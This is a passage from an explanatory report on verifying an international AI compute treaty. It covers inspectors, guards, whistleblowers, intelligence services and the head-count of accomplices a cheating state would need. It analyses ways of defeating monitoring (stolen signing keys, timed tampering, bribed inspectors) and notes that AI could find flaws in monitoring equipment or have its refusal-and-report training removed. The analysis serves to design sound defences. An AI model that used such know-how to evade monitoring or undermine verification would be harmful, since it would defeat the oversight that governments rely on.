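| Authentic: the evidence comes from the stated source and nobody has altered it | Forge readings or certificates | Baker and colleagues: protected signing keys and tamper-evident meters. Scher and Thiergart: chip identities that are harder to fake than serial numbers | A stolen key signs false evidence, or an accurate meter misses a hidden cable |
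| Fresh: the evidence describes the present | Replay an old answer | Petrie: a new random number at each start. Cankaya and colleagues: both sides record when fingerprints arrive | The Prover moves a chip just after it has answered |
| Complete: nothing is missing | Leave out a job, a chip or a building | Baker and colleagues: compute accounting and chain of custody. Cankaya and colleagues: a gateway for all traffic, though only at declared sites | Some chips never entered the records |
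| Bound to one physical device: each identity belongs to a single intact chip | Let one machine answer for thousands | Petrie: licences that each name one chip. Baker and colleagues: identifiers that are hard to fake, backed by inspections | A copied key works until somebody tests the chip itself |

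## Guards, inspectors and insiders

Most of the technical schemes depend on people with physical access to the hardware. A copied key, for example, keeps working until somebody goes into the data centre and tests the chip that is supposed to hold it. Cankaya's monitoring system assumes guards, access controls and inspections. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the state let them in. People can also supply evidence that no device collects, because a government that cheats needs accomplices, who may reveal the cheating.

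### What needs constant watching

Cankaya divides the contents of a monitored data centre by how closely people have to watch them.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Guards, cameras or sensors watch it all the time | People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch; radio and sound from the Prover's servers; the cabling of the Verifier's taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
| Inspectors check random samples | The optical splitters, one-way links and other analogue parts that control where data go; the radio and sound sensors; who made each device; any seals |
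| Nobody trusts it, even after an inspection | For each side, any chip it did not make and assemble at home, and any software that it neither wrote at home nor can verify mathematically |

The division makes sense because some changes would last longer than others. A technician could unplug a tap for ten minutes and reconnect it, and an inspector who came the next day would find nothing wrong. A fake splitter stays in place unless somebody swaps it back, so an occasional visit can find it. A malicious chip might pass every test an inspector could run.

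The guards need little technical knowledge under this scheme. They make sure the devices are installed and wired correctly, while cross-checks between the two sides' equipment cover what is inside a chip. The radio and sound sensors send the Verifier only an alarm, which limits their use for spying.

Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to supply them with power. Both matter because the Prover's engineers control the electricity supply, and a short power cut could give them a few minutes without cameras. According to Baker, the American and Soviet monitors who watched missile plants in each other's countries had their own power system.

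### Escorts, exits and building plans

Nuclear inspectors have worked under mutual suspicion for decades. Under START I, a treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the host country typically escorted inspectors throughout their visit, controlled their travel, supplied some of their instruments and examined the rest. The inspectors could test the instruments on objects with known properties to check for sabotage. In some inspections they also patrolled the perimeter and searched vehicles leaving the site.

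At three missile assembly plants, the two countries went further and sent 30 monitors to live and work nearby. The monitors stayed outside the plants, where they watched the fence and examined anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. They used an X-ray scanner when simpler measurements were not enough.

This would work well against a Prover that tried to drive 5,000 servers out of the gate, but much less well against a technician carrying out a disk in a coat pocket or bringing in a small device for tapping a server's memory. An AI data centre would need searches of people as well as lorries, both entering and leaving.

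Inspectors also have to know the building's layout. IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its floor plans during and after construction. They mostly use their eyes and simple measuring tools, but sometimes bring equipment that can detect alterations to a room or hidden rooms underground. Many AI data centres would be finished before a treaty began, so inspectors would have missed their construction, when a concealed hall is easiest to see.

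The length of notice also affects how much tampering a Prover can undo before inspectors arrive. Baker reports that states which accept the IAEA's stronger inspection rules must admit inspectors on 2 hours' notice instead of 24 for certain inspections. If a Prover has altered its servers and has ten technicians who each take half an hour to restore one, they could restore 480 servers in 24 hours but only 40 in 2.

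Some parts need more study than a visit allows. Cankaya wants the analogue parts to be replaceable while the system is running, so that inspectors can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory. The Prover could use the swap to introduce an altered part, so the spares need the same protection as the originals, and both sides would have to guard the stock.

### Bribes, plants and recruits

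An inspector with a key to the server room is an obvious person to bribe. The Prover might also plant one of its own people among the Verifier's technicians. Cankaya proposes mixed teams to stop inspectors from stealing the Prover's secrets. These teams would also protect the Verifier against inspectors who have changed sides.

Suppose the Prover has secretly recruited one inspector in ten. If inspectors went alone, the Prover would control one visit in ten. If the Verifier drew teams of three at random just before each visit, the Prover would control all three members about once in 1,000 visits, or almost three years of daily visits. One such visit might be enough to replace a single monitor, but not to carry out the key theft described earlier, in which ten technicians needed six working weeks to open every server.

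A single inspector recruited by the Prover can still do harm by revealing in advance which servers the team will open. The Verifier can prevent this by drawing the sample only when the team arrives, and it can also limit what each inspector knows. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others secret so that a Prover has to worry about checks it doesn't know about.

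Inspections also create a risk for the Prover, because they put a rival's employees next to its engineers. An intelligence service could use the visits to find people who are in debt, resentful or frightened, and recruit them to steal model weights rather than to report violations. Baker and colleagues think a Prover might trust an international body more than a rival government, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

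### How many people one attack needs

In the key theft scenario, the Prover wants to run a forbidden training job on 40,000 declared chips for 90 days, using stolen signing keys to forge the chips' certificates. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about such a violation. The numbers in the table are assumptions, included here to show how the roles add up. The last column assumes that AI systems do most of the research and engineering.

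| Step | Who does it | People | People, if AI does most of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on the violation and coordinate it | Officials, executives, managers | 10 | 10 |
| Find a flaw and rehearse the attack on a replica | Hardware security researchers, laboratory staff | 15 | 5 |
| Open 5,000 servers and take the keys | Technicians | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the work away from cameras, or explain it | Guards, camera operators, site managers | 10 | 10 |
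| Forge records of permitted work | AI engineers | 10 | 2 |
| Run the forbidden job | AI researchers and engineers | 60 | 5 |
| Keep the cluster running | Operators, maintenance staff | 15 | 15 |
| Total | | 130 | 57 |

If each of the 130 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the violation in time, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73 per cent. If there were no monitoring equipment to defeat, the Prover could skip the four middle steps and would need only 85 people, which lowers the chance to 57 per cent. So hardware that the Prover can break still helps, because breaking it requires 45 more people, any of whom might report the violation.

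The loyalty of the team matters as much as its size. If vetting reduced each person's chance of talking to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 130 people talks would fall to 12 per cent. Without that vetting, the Prover would have to cut the team to 13 people to get the same result.

Some of the roles are hard to fill secretly. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good research on attacking hardware, and that they all know each other. The same academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. A Verifier could plausibly offer most of the leading researchers a way to report an approach from their government. It could not do this for specialists who have spent their careers inside an intelligence agency and never published.

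### Whistleblowers

The best available evidence on the size of real projects comes from the credits of published models, which Baker and colleagues counted.

| Model or family | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, so the table does not show that Gemini took four times as many people as GPT-4. The lists probably leave out many possible witnesses, such as construction workers, suppliers and product staff, and the GPT-4 figures exclude Microsoft, which supplied the infrastructure. The lists also come from companies that wanted a commercial product and had no reason to keep the team small. A secret project would not need people to polish the model for customers.

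A witness needs a safe way to talk. Ordinary privacy tools such as Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, do not protect someone who is under camera surveillance or whose computer the state has already hacked. Baker and colleagues propose requiring the Prover to send its relevant staff on regular visits to a nearby office guarded by the Verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the Prover could not tell who had talked.

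An employee at the office could read the part of the Prover's declaration that concerns their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise but whose screen neither can see. Even employees who know nothing about a violation could then serve as witnesses. For example, if the Prover declared that its translation models used 40,000 chips, an engineer on that project who remembers using 25,000 would notice the difference without having heard of the forbidden run.

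TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. To interview all of them for half an hour a month, the Verifier would need about 600 rooms in constant use during working hours. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest inviting mainly the most relevant staff. The Prover could then leave people off the list or send impostors. The Verifier could check research publications for names missing from the list and ask visitors about the work they claim to do. An impostor might also decide to tell the Verifier about the deception.

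Whistleblowers usually take a large personal risk, so most proposals offer them something in return. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a treaty could also promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after someone had independently confirmed the accusation.

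### Interviews and intelligence services

An interview can expose a violation even if the employee tries to hide it, because accomplices have to keep their stories consistent under questioning. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect employees from a bullying inspector, but few would accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

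Researchers disagree about lie detectors. Scher lists research on them as an option and thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better ones, because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence services do not need the Prover's cooperation, and they have the strongest record of finding secret sites. Baker examined the four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special inspection powers it received after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures had led it to such a site first.

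*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, builds on this experience. Its verification body would get key intelligence mainly from member states, and the United States and China would each keep doing their own checks. Baker and colleagues think this could somewhat reassure countries with weaker intelligence services, since each rival has good reason to expose the other.

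The nuclear record is less encouraging about how quickly countries catch violations. The United States accused Russia of breaking a treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. It probably still found the violation before Russia gained a substantial advantage, but only because missiles take years to test and deploy, whereas a forbidden training run in the example takes 90 days.

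Secret information is also hard to use in public. The accused state can dismiss it as disinformation, and other governments remember that confident intelligence about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong. A tip is therefore most useful for deciding where to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power, so governments might also be unwilling to use the same clause in an AI treaty, even when a site looks suspicious.

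### Why insiders might stay silent

A state that plans to cheat can vet and watch its accomplices, pay them well, and punish their relatives if they leave. It can also divide the work so that the technicians who open the servers believe they are repairing them, and the engineers who run the job believe the treaty allows it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that people inside a secret project may fear what they are building. That fear could be a strong motive for somebody who believes superintelligence threatens everyone. But a government would try to recruit people who do not believe this, or who think their country must build it first. The motive is also weaker if the treaty forbids something less frightening, such as a training run slightly above an agreed limit.

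Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether rewards and protected visits would overcome a major effort to buy staff loyalty and limit what each person knows. They still think each of the three layers based on people could in principle address all four verification subgoals. Scher and Thiergart go further and consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. None of these sources tests the claim against a state that expected such a programme and prepared for it, so nobody can reliably say whether the 1 per cent assumed above is right.

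### Rules about research

People matter even more if a treaty restricts research as well as computation. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. Among the eight methods for finding secret projects, whistleblowers rank first, ahead of intelligence gathering and interviews. Polygraphs and sting operations, in which an agent offers to hire researchers for a fake secret project, rank last.

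For organisations that declare their work, Scher prefers automated checks, such as AI systems that read code and report only signs of forbidden research. Human methods would supplement these checks. Auditors could work permanently inside an AI company, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Five or more employees from different departments could regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way, though Scher expects this to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

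Research leaves little physical evidence. One analysis that Scher cites found that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $240,000 at the price used earlier, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for a treaty body to keep a list.

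### When AI systems do the work

That list becomes less useful as AI takes over research. Scher wrote in 2026 that leading AI companies were working to automate their own engineers and researchers. People were still important, but Scher expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. By the time a treaty took effect, AI systems might be doing much or all of AI research.

In the example, automation reduces the number of accomplices from 130 to 57 and the chance that somebody talks from 73 to 44 per cent. Most of the remaining 57 are technicians, guards, operators and managers. Automation would replace fewer people in a secret building project, which also needs construction crews, electricians, chip suppliers and staff to handle the money. A Prover with capable AI might therefore prefer to misuse a cluster it already has.

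Scher concludes more broadly that as long as research needs both experts and chips, a Verifier can look for either. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only the chips, and an AI system is much easier to copy and conceal than a person.

Governments can monitor AI systems closely without raising the same legal and moral objections as monitoring people would. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. A Prover could remove that training or never carry it out, but the people who arranged this would become potential witnesses. The training is a weak safeguard against a state that controls the whole development process, though it might stop a company acting alone.

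### Whether people and hardware fail together

Baker and colleagues are right to treat their layers as largely independent for some failures. A flaw in a chip's memory encryption does not make an engineer less likely to talk, and a power meter is no less accurate when the workforce is frightened. An attack on either kind of check can also be exposed by the other, as the extra 45 witnesses show.

The separation is weaker where people operate the hardware checks. The same inspector may read the seals, choose the chips for testing and collect the camera recordings, so one bribe could spoil several seemingly separate pieces of evidence. The Verifier can reduce this risk by giving these jobs to different teams. It has less control over the Prover's police, who can silence witnesses and keep the technicians' work secret. Capable AI could weaken both kinds of check by finding flaws in the monitoring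 equipment and replacing the engineers who might have reported them.

Foreign intelligence is the layer least exposed to these shared failures because its officers need neither access from the Prover nor data from the monitoring equipment. It is also the slowest layer and the hardest to turn into evidence that others will accept. For a hidden cluster, the only options left are the records of where chips went and the people who know where the building is.
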